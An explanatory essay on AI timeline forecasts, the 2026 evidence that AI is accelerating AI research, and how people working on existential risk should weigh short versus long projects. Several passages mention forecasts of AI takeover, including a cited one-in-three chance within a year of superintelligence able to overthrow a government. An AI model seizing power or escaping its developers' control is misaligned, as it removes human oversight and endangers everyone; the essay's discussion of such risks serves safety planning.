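# How short AI timelines change the plans of people working on existential risk

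## What AI timelines are and how the estimates have moved

People who work to prevent human extinction or some other permanent catastrophe often take on projects that need five years or more to do much good, such as a doctorate, a book or a new organisation. Anyone who starts one in late 2026 has to guess whether artificial intelligence will overtake it, either by doing the same work faster or by changing the world so much that the work no longer matters. That guess depends on an AI timeline, which is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect, ideally given as probabilities spread over many years.

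The people who plan around these estimates are a small, fairly young field. Some are AI safety researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend and to detect when they don't. Others work on AI policy or on biosecurity, mostly preventing engineered pandemics. Funders pay for the work, and career advisers such as the charity 80,000 Hours help newcomers enter it. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". That field now has hundreds of practitioners. AI safety is somewhat older, though the forecaster Eli Lifland has the impression that very little effort went into it until the middle or late 2010s.

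Many of these people are connected through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. It supplies much of the field's staff and money. In 2009, for example, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away a good part of their income over their careers, and he later wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. He says many people now working on the largest risks tell him the book brought them to this work. Not everyone in the field belongs to the movement, but its debates about timelines reach most of them.

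### What a timeline measures

Two forecasters who give different dates for "AGI" may be using different definitions. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, but the term has no agreed boundary. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see from below but whose edge they can't locate once they reach the mist. In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems already count as AGI. Ord uses a slightly higher threshold, but he accepts that whether they qualify is now debatable.

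Careful forecasters therefore name a threshold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses several. The lowest is the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point where the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which amounts to full automation of AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Above that is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

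Other thresholds include cost or effects on the world. A survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Ord prefers to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that has changed civilisation, for instance by doubling the pace of technological progress or making half of all people permanently unemployable, or that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong. He chose this threshold because people generally want their plans to produce results before it is reached. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, adds other milestones that people have in mind when they talk about timelines,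 including when human decisions can no longer change the outcome and when everyone is dead.

People disagree about how far apart these milestones are. If AI that does AI research speeds up progress enormously, the Automated Coder and transformative AI could arrive within a year or two of each other. Otherwise, decades could separate them, and the same person could sensibly answer "2028" to one question and "2045" to another.

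### Reading a skewed forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the work on *AI 2027*, publishes his forecasts in unusual detail, and Ord uses one of them to show what a full timeline looks like. It forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single most likely year, or mode, was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median, the year by which such AI was as likely as not to exist, was 2030. His 80% interval, the range between the 10% and 90% points, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

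The peak comes before the median because the curve is lopsided. It rises steeply over the next few years, then trails off across many later years that each have little probability. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project attributes this long tail partly to an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and the number of human researchers. Progress that would take a year or two now would take longer later, so the same uncertainty spans more years.

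Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term. The forecast gives a 28% probability to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. A minister who heard only "about four years" would probably picture three to five years, and would miss the possibility of next year or the 2050s.

Single numbers can also make people seem to disagree more than they do. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100, so most people would think his view is far from Kokotajlo's. But he thinks some of the disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. One person may stress that the world could change within a few years and another that 10 or 20 years is more likely than a few, and both claims are true under Ord's distribution.

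The difference is still large for someone with a five-year project. Ord reports a forecast by Kokotajlo that puts the chance of expert-beating AI before the end of 2031 between 50% and 63%. Ord's own estimate is about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. The thresholds differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the project would more likely than not finish too late on Kokotajlo's forecast, while on Ord's it would have about an 80% chance of finishing in time.

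### From fifty years to five, and back a little

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has the most convenient public record. Ord reproduces an 80,000 Hours graph in which the average Metaculus forecast for AGI falls from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023, asking when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Ord, the researchers' estimates shortened by about 30% between the surveys, though the 80% intervals of the combined forecasts still stretched from years to centuries. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, also put AGI considerably earlier than it had in 2022. The review cautions that Samotsvety's members have a particular interest in AI, and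 that skill at predicting near-term events may not carry over to something this distant and strange.

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have also changed. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, wrote an essay about how "long" timelines have become "crazy short". As Ord summarises her, before the release of ChatGPT a short timeline meant something like 10 to 20 years, which was a reason to start preparing early. A long one meant that nothing suggested AGI within 30 years, and it might not come this century. The short camp now includes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might come by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Many of those who argue for long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which would have counted as a short timeline before ChatGPT.

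Individual forecasters have moved in different directions. In 2023, Kokotajlo, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, each forecast when AI could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of the time. Their medians were far apart, but their curves overlapped a good deal. Since then, Ord notes, Kokotajlo's curve has shifted later and Erdil's earlier.

Then, during 2025, several prominent forecasts moved later. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had gone from January 2032 to April 2030 in the few months before early 2025. By late October 2025 it had moved back about three years, to June 2033, with the middle half of forecasts running from October 2028 to June 2045. It had barely changed by February 2026, when a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki showed April 2033.

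*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI research automating itself during 2027, which was the group's most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. By the middle of 2025, the group's revised models gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, with about a 25 to 40% chance of their arriving by the end of 2027, according to Lifland. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. After news articles reported the later dates, the group published a clarification in January 2026 to correct what it saw as common misunderstandings.

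Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

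### The turn in 2026

Estimates shortened again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. By mid-2026 the Metaculus median for general AI had returned to November 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly every group had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, and company leaders mostly overestimated progress, but only slightly. This is consistent with *AI 2027* having been marked down, because progress was slower than in that very fast scenario but faster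 than in most other forecasts.

Expectations could go out of date quickly, as one small example shows. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model scored 3.1 hours.

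But forecasters changed their estimates most in response to evidence that AI had begun to speed up AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. An outside check, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed in November. A small team from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining the company, using data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, as well as employee surveys and interviews with about 15 employees.

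The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how uncertain these numbers are. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't retrace the reasoning.

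Five days later the AI Futures Project published new forecasts. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. The speed-up from AI was now five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*, which had looked too fast at the start of the year. They estimated when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in several ways. A straight-line projection of recent gains in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The group's main model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. The group had published the post in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain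 errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of such a system before 2029, but now all of them thought it would probably arrive during 2027.

Other people's estimates also moved. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and formerly led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, described a possible takeover by AI systems within a year in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). Patel's own median had been 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does. By late November he was defending an earlier date for superintelligence, arguably the harder threshold, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) described coming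 to see that enormous changes might be months rather than years away.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction in which people were revising their estimates but thought some were going too far too fast. He also complained that they should have reacted to much of the news months earlier, since the companies had already been describing their internal pace. He added that all such forecasts are difficult because, when growth is exponential, a small change in how fast it accelerates can shift the date a long way.

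Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, still gave one of the later estimates. In a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil attributed their disagreement mainly to the "software-only singularity". This is the idea that AI systems could keep finding better methods even with a fixed supply of chips, and that each improvement would help them find the next, so that years of progress would take months. Erdil thought this was 10 to 20% likely over the following three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

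| Forecaster | Date of statement | Threshold | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | 10 November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo (in Patel) | 27 November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Christiano (in Patel) | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
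| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | 24 November 2026 | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |
| Erdil (in Patel) | 27 November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil (in Patel) | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | First general AI system publicly announced | Median November 2030 |
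| Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms professionals at up to five times their cost | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The panel's experts gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI existed. Assuming this happened, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years. Superforecasters on the same panel gave a median of 2047, under the same condition. Both groups answered months before METR's assessment came out.

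The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 and Christiano's one-in-three estimate are also conditional on nobody substantially slowing AI development on purpose. If companies or governments did slow it, the dates would be later.

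## The case for planning around an early date

Someone can share Ord's view that transformative AI is probably more than a decade away and still plan as though it will arrive in three years. A plan's value depends on how likely a scenario is and on how much good the effort does if that scenario comes about, which people in this debate call leverage. If the chance of transformative AI within five years is 20%, as Ord estimates, effort aimed at those years is the better bet if its leverage is more than four times that of effort aimed at later dates. If the chance is 50%, any advantage in leverage is enough. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also separates probability from leverage, though its title indicates doubt that short timelines have a clear advantage in leverage.

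A commenter on Ord's essay agreed that forecasts should be broad but still thought that most people in the field, or at least most of its talent, should concentrate on early dates. The commenter argued that early dates were likely enough to plan for, more dangerous and easier to plan around, that too few people were working on them, and that work aimed at them should mostly still help if AI comes later. In 2023, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, had also argued that nobody can go back and help with an early scenario once it has passed. The writer moderately favoured focusing on short timelines, but noted that some people who had read drafts disagreed.

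### How likely is likely enough

The commenter put the chance of full automation of AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. These figures were close to the commenter's own view before deferring to other experts. Deferring would widen the spread and move the median later, but also raise the chance of a very early date. The commenter deliberately gave the less deferential numbers because readers count the same opinion many times when forecasters adjust towards one another before publishing. The commenter also admitted that the arguments for these numbers are neither clear-cut nor easy to lay out.

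Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research made an argument that requires a much lower probability. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), he thought AI might replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027, but asked sceptical readers only to give such a scenario more than a 10% chance. He argued that this was enough to require a plan, and that models had become so capable that acting without one was irresponsible. He wanted the companies to publish their plans, leaving out any secrets, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise and improve them. This is a good argument for having a plan, but it doesn't settle how many people should work on it. The commenter's conclusion about most of the field's talent needs either a higher probability or much more leverage.

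The probabilities have moved back and forth. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2024) gave the end of 2027 as his median for AGI, defined as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. In February 2026 he added a note moving his median to the end of 2029. His predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish, and AI progress had changed the real world less than he expected. On 17 November he returned to the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic.

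*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why the doubled pace that METR found is a bigger change than it sounds. A model's abilities depend on computing power and on the methods for using it. If AI has sped up only the methods, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where both matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so AI must have multiplied the researchers' labour four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further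 acceleration over that period.

The November revisions are not fully independent of one another, because they lean heavily on one report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published the same month. Lifland and colleagues name it as the biggest single influence on their new dates. Jurkovic contributed to it, and Cotra works at METR, though not on the report. METR cautioned that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

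Still, the case doesn't depend on the November dates being right. Even Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The recent record also doesn't suggest that forecasters tend to predict dates that are too early. Todd found that over the previous 18 months, even the predictions of company leaders, the most optimistic group, would have done well if listeners had taken "six months" to mean six to 18 months. Someone who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has better grounds to reject the premise, since the panel's forecasts, which predate METR's assessment, put little probability on the next five years.

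### More danger and fewer people

If transformative AI comes in 2028, the people already in the field will have done most of the safety work anyone ever does. By 2045, concern will probably have spread and today's students will have become experienced researchers and officials, so the people now in the field will have done only a small part of the work. One more person therefore adds proportionally more to the total if AI comes early. The forum writer thought this was among the strongest considerations on either side.

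In his 2024 post, Jurkovic also lists things humanity would need to survive an early arrival of AGI but didn't yet have. He wrote that AI companies had no adequate plan for safely handing research over to AI agents, and that their security wasn't good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. He also expected AGI to upset the military balance between countries, and mostly for that reason put the chance of nuclear war in the following decade at around 15%. Nearly two years later, Lifland and colleagues still judged that companies were not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, that is, to make its goals match what its developers intend.

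However, as the forum writer pointed out, the danger in a scenario matters to a plan only so far as somebody can change the outcome, and a risk near 50% is probably easier to shift than one near 0 or 100%. One reader asked Jurkovic why he felt he had any agency, since if AGI was so close, the outcome was surely already settled, or one person could move it by 0.1% at most. Jurkovic replied that research, policy and advocacy could all still use more people. He said a near date might make the problem less tractable, but it also made each person a larger share of the total effort.

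That is a reasonable answer for the field as a whole. It's weaker for many of the people in it, and Jurkovic's own post shows why. He left "the AI safety community" off his list of important players because he thought outsiders without money, standing or unusually important ideas wouldn't have much influence on what happened. A student who knows nobody at an AI company or in government could find that they can do almost nothing in an early scenario, even though more people are badly needed.

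### Planning around today's companies and methods

Someone planning for 2028, unlike someone planning for 2045, can say which companies will probably be in front, which officials will be in office and roughly how developers will train their systems. The forum writer observed that many safety researchers consider most early alignment work unlikely to be useful, largely because the people doing it couldn't know what advanced AI would look like.

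Jurkovic thought three years was far easier to plan for than ten because the pieces were "mostly all in place". He told readers to write down what they would do by the end of 2025, 2026 and 2027, and to "speedrun everything". He suggested that anyone planning to spend a year at an unimportant machine-learning company to qualify for a leading one consider applying to the leading one straight away.

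The commenter who replied to Ord also claimed that planning for a near date makes it easier to think in "near mode", the concrete, practical way people tend to think about things close to them, and expected this to protect against some biases. It's plausible that someone who has to act next spring will notice problems that a person thinking about the 2040s would miss. But people can also think concretely about things that don't happen, and the commenter cited no evidence for the claim.

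Jurkovic's story for 2025 to 2027 has held up fairly well on the technology, since he has returned to his original date after a 2025 that looked slow. But the story also has the US government locking down the leading AI companies in late 2026, with oversight close to nationalisation, and this had not happened by mid-November of that year. Because he expected the lockdown, Jurkovic advised readers to protect their chances of a security clearance by avoiding debt and unnecessary foreign contacts.

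In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026), he now advised nontechnical people to press AI companies for a pause or sharp slowdown without government involvement, or to lobby California's state government for one. He recommended lobbying Washington if a far more severe AI incident came first. He also thought most nontechnical people in AI safety were doing work unlikely to produce results in the 6 to 12 months that might be left. His detailed plan needed replacing in less than two years, even though his forecast of the technology had returned to where it started.

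Hobbhahn's call for an explicit plan has held up better than the assumptions behind his own. He imagined a company that would follow any plan that delayed it by no more than three months, and he assumed that nobody would be willing to stop racing. A commenter objected that he had also left out governments, and that a plan built around government action would look very different. By November 2026, several of the people with the earliest forecasts were trying to change what he had taken as fixed. Lifland and colleagues, as well as Jurkovic, wanted companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state.

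### Whether early work keeps its value

Much of the case depends on whether work planned around an early date is still useful if AI comes late. The commenter expected work on short timelines to transfer pretty well to longer ones in most areas, without doing much harm there. They thought work on long timelines tended to transfer less well to short ones. This was an impression from practice, and the commenter gave no examples.

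The forum writer, who marked the same point as uncertain, did give examples. Research on how to supervise AI whose work people can't easily check would be useful whether the date is early or late, as would US regulation of AI and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Other plans would probably take too long if the date is early: outreach to school pupils, working up from local office to national politics, and moving to a more influential country and waiting years for citizenship.

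Long-term research may be worth more in an early scenario than those examples suggest. *Short timelines don't devalue long horizon research* (2025) argues that a research agenda that would take people decades to finish could still matter, because they could hand it to a capable AI half done. Without such an agenda, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The value of a half-finished agenda depends on how well people can direct an AI to continue it. The argument doesn't apply to a political career, which can't be handed to an AI partway through.

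Short-term work can go out of date. The forum writer's own counterexample was safety research that assumes today's deep learning, which a different way of building AI could make irrelevant. Ord notes that there were no large language models nine years before his essay. This is in tension with the argument that near-term plans can be specific. The more a plan relies on today's executives, officials and training methods, the more it benefits from knowledge of them, but the more of it will stop working when they change. Interpretability methods that work on many kinds of neural network would transfer well, but people could sensibly have worked on them even if they expected AI to arrive much later. A campaign to make one company pause by the middle of 2027 depends heavily on present circumstances. If AI turns out to be 15 years away, the campaign's contacts and the precedent it set might still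 help, but much of its original purpose will have gone.

Work can also stay relevant without being worth doing early. *You should delay engineering heavy research* compares AI research to space travel, where a probe launched in 2040 could overtake one launched in 2025 because engines had improved. Suppose a safety experiment needs a year of programming today, but in 11 months AI will let the same team do it in one month. A team that waits will finish on the same day as a team that starts now, and will have 11 months for other work. The post's rule is to put off any larger project unless there is a clear reason to do it now. The rule still allows early work whose value depends on its timing, such as finding evidence of a risk before a company decides whether to release a model.

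The commenter was most sympathetic to an objection about work that aims to make the future much better, not just to prevent a catastrophe. Such work may have more leverage if AI comes late. If it does, and if it also deserves a large share of the field's effort, the case for concentrating on early dates is much weaker. The commenter accepted neither claim but was very uncertain about both.

These points support the transfer argument for general technical research and for skills that many employers want. The argument is much weaker for campaigns and large engineering projects, so people would do better to judge whether each project transfers than to assume one answer for all short-term work.

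### Why nobody can go back

The forum writer argued that planning for too early a date is usually the less harmful mistake, since people who make it have time left to correct it. The writer's comparison was much like that of a student who is wrong about when an essay is due, and either hands it in early or misses the deadline and may fail the course.

The same post illustrates this with a toy example. Suppose only 500 people ever work on AI safety, and transformative AI will arrive in either ten years or twenty, with equal probability. If they split their time evenly between the two scenarios during the first decade, each scenario gets 2,500 person-years of work, and the late one then gets another 5,000 in the second decade. To give the scenarios equal effort, all 500 people would have to spend the first decade on the early one, even though the two are equally likely. If new people join along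 the way, as they probably will, the late scenario gets even more.

The deadline for useful work may also fall well before the AI arrives. In Jurkovic's 2024 story, AI does most of the leading company's research from the start of 2027, and by the end of 2028 people can no longer contribute to the technical side. In his 2026 forecast, the median date for superintelligence is perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development, but he thinks the chance to arrange a slowdown could run out months earlier. Some choices might remain open afterwards, including how to use the AI and share what it produces. But someone who expects transformative AI in 2032 may have good reason to treat 2030 as the deadline.

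The toy example shows how to equalise person-years, which isn't the same as doing the most good. It also assumes that all the work for the late scenario can wait until the second decade, and the forum writer conceded that some of it can't. International agreements and the careers of senior officials take many years to build. People who haven't started on them by the tenth year can't go back and do so either.

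The argument also applies again every year. In 2030, if transformative AI still hasn't arrived, it might be two or three years away, and by the same reasoning people should put those years first. People who always followed this reasoning would never begin the slow projects, however long AI took. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a debate between two people worried about existential risk. The one who doubts that AGI is near complains that the field already puts too much into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years.

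## The case for planning across many possible dates

Ord wrote *Broad Timelines* partly to defend slow projects of this kind. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, he said he had been frustrated by some people in the field who declared that everyone should do only work that could produce results within about 12 months. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, hadn't heard anyone take quite so strict a view. Ord conceded that such people might only want to discourage projects that take too long. But he thought they were advising people whose options they had never considered, such as someone in another profession who would need a year of study before starting in AI policy.

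### Why Ord wants a wide forecast

The essay, which Forethought published in March 2026, starts from the long-standing disagreement among experts about timelines. When two equally well-informed people disagree, each should expect the other to have the clearer view about half the time. Someone who is sure that AI will transform the world within three years has to treat many of these experts as almost certainly wrong. The experts also come from different fields, including economists who have studied earlier waves of automation, and no one person is well placed to judge all the relevant knowledge. Ord concludes that people should have "broad" timelines, with their probability spread over many years, rather than short or long ones.

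Ord adds that careful forecasters already give wide ranges. In Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Kokotajlo's interval is narrower, but in July 2026 it still ran from nine months to 14 years. Ord's runs from three years to 100.

Better data on AI progress may not narrow these ranges much. METR has found that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially. If that trend continues perfectly, forecasters can read off the graph the year AI will reach any given length. But as Ord points out, nobody knows what length corresponds to transformative AI.

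Wiblin worried about relying on the forecasters' wide ranges. The AI Futures Project had spent much more time modelling early dates than late ones, so the late part of its curves might mean little more than "or it could take a lot longer". Some of the probability on late dates might also reflect a war or a treaty rather than technical difficulty. Ord replied that most plans depend on when the AI will exist, whatever causes the delay. If a moratorium lasts until the late 2030s, a safety researcher has those extra years to look for better methods. This is a good reason not to base deadlines directly on forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown, including the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues.

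Ord's argument from disagreement supports a wide range of dates better than it supports any particular median. The argument is also strongest when the people who disagree have the same evidence, but METR's staff have seen data from inside Anthropic that outsiders haven't. Ord repeated his 2038 median in July, when he thought AI-driven research probably wouldn't cause an explosion in AI's abilities. METR's report four months later provided evidence on that question. Someone who accepts the case for a wide forecast could still think the whole forecast should move earlier.

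### Hedging and betting

When a forecast is this wide, it is a mistake to plan for only one year, even the most likely one. Ord divides a forecast by Kokotajlo into presidential terms, and the next term is the most likely, at 35%. Someone who planned only for that term would be unprepared if AI came during the current one, and would miss the chance to use the extra time if it came later.

Ord expects government ministers to make two other mistakes. Some may hear that the experts don't know and feel free to assume whichever credible date is most convenient. Others may wait for the uncertainty to clear, but Ord thinks this probably won't happen until the changes are under way, when only the crudest responses will be possible. He compares the situation to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan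 now, because there may be no time for anything else, but it should also start on earthworks that could divert the lava if the eruption comes later.

Hedging here means giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for them. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge much more than they do. He thinks people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly, and he worries that they've gone further and are betting on an early date, though he isn't sure because it's hard to know everything the field is working on. His main evidence is that he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. This evidence is fairly weak, since people don't always do what the pleas recommend. One commenter on the essay thought specialists were hedging badly. In the commenter's experience, researchers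 working on AI problems other than alignment almost never asked how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. Ord thinks governments are making the bigger mistake.

Ord thinks the field should make sure that somebody is working on each plausible period, according to Wiblin's summary in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). Individuals should specialise in whichever period suits their opportunities rather than hedge across all of them. Mowshowitz has a stricter test. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that the crucial events won't happen in 2027, or if it assumes they will and has no fallback. A five-year research programme fails the first part of this test, though Ord would still want someone to run it. Both could be right if Mowshowitz's rule applies to the field's overall plan. It's too strict for each person's plan, because it would rule out nearly everything that takes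 years to build. Ord's division of labour also has a practical problem, because people can only fill the gaps if they know roughly what everyone else is doing, and he admits that he doesn't.

### What a book is worth if AI might come first

Ord uses his own work as an example. After *The Precipice* came out, he thought there wasn't enough time to write another book, but he now believes he gave that argument too much weight. By his estimate, a book needs about five years to have a real effect. The author has to plan it, get a publishing deal and write it. The publisher then takes about a year to print it, and it needs another year or more to influence people. He puts the chance of transformative AI within those five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have expected from it.

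This calculation assumes that the book has all its effect at the end of the fifth year. But people may keep reading a successful book for a decade, and transformative AI in the seventh year would cut much of that short. So 80% is probably slightly too high, although an author can also do some good earlier by giving talks about the ideas.

The book loses more of its value for someone who expects AI sooner. With a 50% chance of AI within five years, it keeps half its value. Kokotajlo's forecast of a 50 to 63% chance that AI will beat experts before the end of 2031 leaves it with 37 to 50%. The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues leaves it with even less. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, when an author who started in December 2026 would still be writing. The chance that it arrives between then and the end of 2031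 reduces the book's value further. These forecasts use different thresholds from Ord's, so the comparison is rough.

The share of value left doesn't yet show whether to write the book, because the author could do something quicker. Suppose the quicker project would be worth 1 unit if AI comes after five years and L units if it comes sooner, where L is above 1 if early scenarios offer more leverage. The book is worth B units if it's in time and nothing if it isn't. If p is the chance that AI comes within five years, the book is the better choice when

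B > 1 + L × p / (1 − p)

The table shows how large B has to be if the quicker project does the same amount of good in both cases (L = 1) and if it does four times as much good when AI comes early (L = 4).

| Chance of AI within five years | Share of the book's value left | Minimum B if L = 1 | Minimum B if L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord) | 80% | 1.25 | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 63% | 37% | 2.7 | 7.8 |
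| 80% | 20% | 5 | 17 |

Ord says it's not uncommon for someone's best option to be several times better than their second best. At his odds, a book three times as good as the alternative is worth writing whether or not early scenarios have extra leverage. At 50 or 63%, it's worth writing only if they have no extra leverage, and at 80% it isn't worth writing at all. A book ten times as good is worth writing in every case except at 80% with extra leverage.

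A wide forecast can still favour work on early dates once the stakes are considered. Ord accepts much of this. He says in the essay that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work now more valuable, and that in some cases this matters more than the chance of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best option about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. This is a big concession from the main defender of slow projects, since it implies that about half of these people should switch to something faster.

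In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord also agreed with most of the reply to him from people who expect AI soon, and said he had perhaps focused too much on the risk of finishing late. But he thought their points applied to some people much more than others. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035 could sensibly keep going, especially after spending a year working towards it. He also thought it would be a mistake to ask Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, to drop his search for a different kind of AI with stronger safety guarantees. If governments become willing to delay superintelligence, already having a credible, safer way to get the benefits may make it easier for them to agree.

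Ord's argument depends heavily on slow projects doing far more good than quick ones. He thinks a tenfold advantage isn't unusual, and his best example is Giving What We Can, which now has more than 10,000 members. This shows that a slow project can do an enormous amount of good, but he chose the example because it succeeded. Most new organisations don't grow like that, so someone deciding whether to start one should base their estimate on the average result, including the failures.

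He also thinks people avoid slow projects, such as writing a book, because they imagine feeling like a "chump" if AI arrived just as the publisher was typesetting it. But the decision to write the book could still have been a good one.

### What a late date would change

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects roughly today's world, with the same American president, leading companies and main technologies. If it arrives in 2035, he thinks much of that could be different:

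- The US president will be someone elected after the next term, and the United States may no longer be a reliable ally of Europe.
- A burst investment bubble may have wiped out today's leading AI companies, or governments may have taken over the most advanced work through national or international projects.
- American limits on chip exports may have backfired, by giving China 13 years and a strong reason to build its own chip industry. China may also have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's biggest source of chips.
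- Developers may have replaced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with something quite different.
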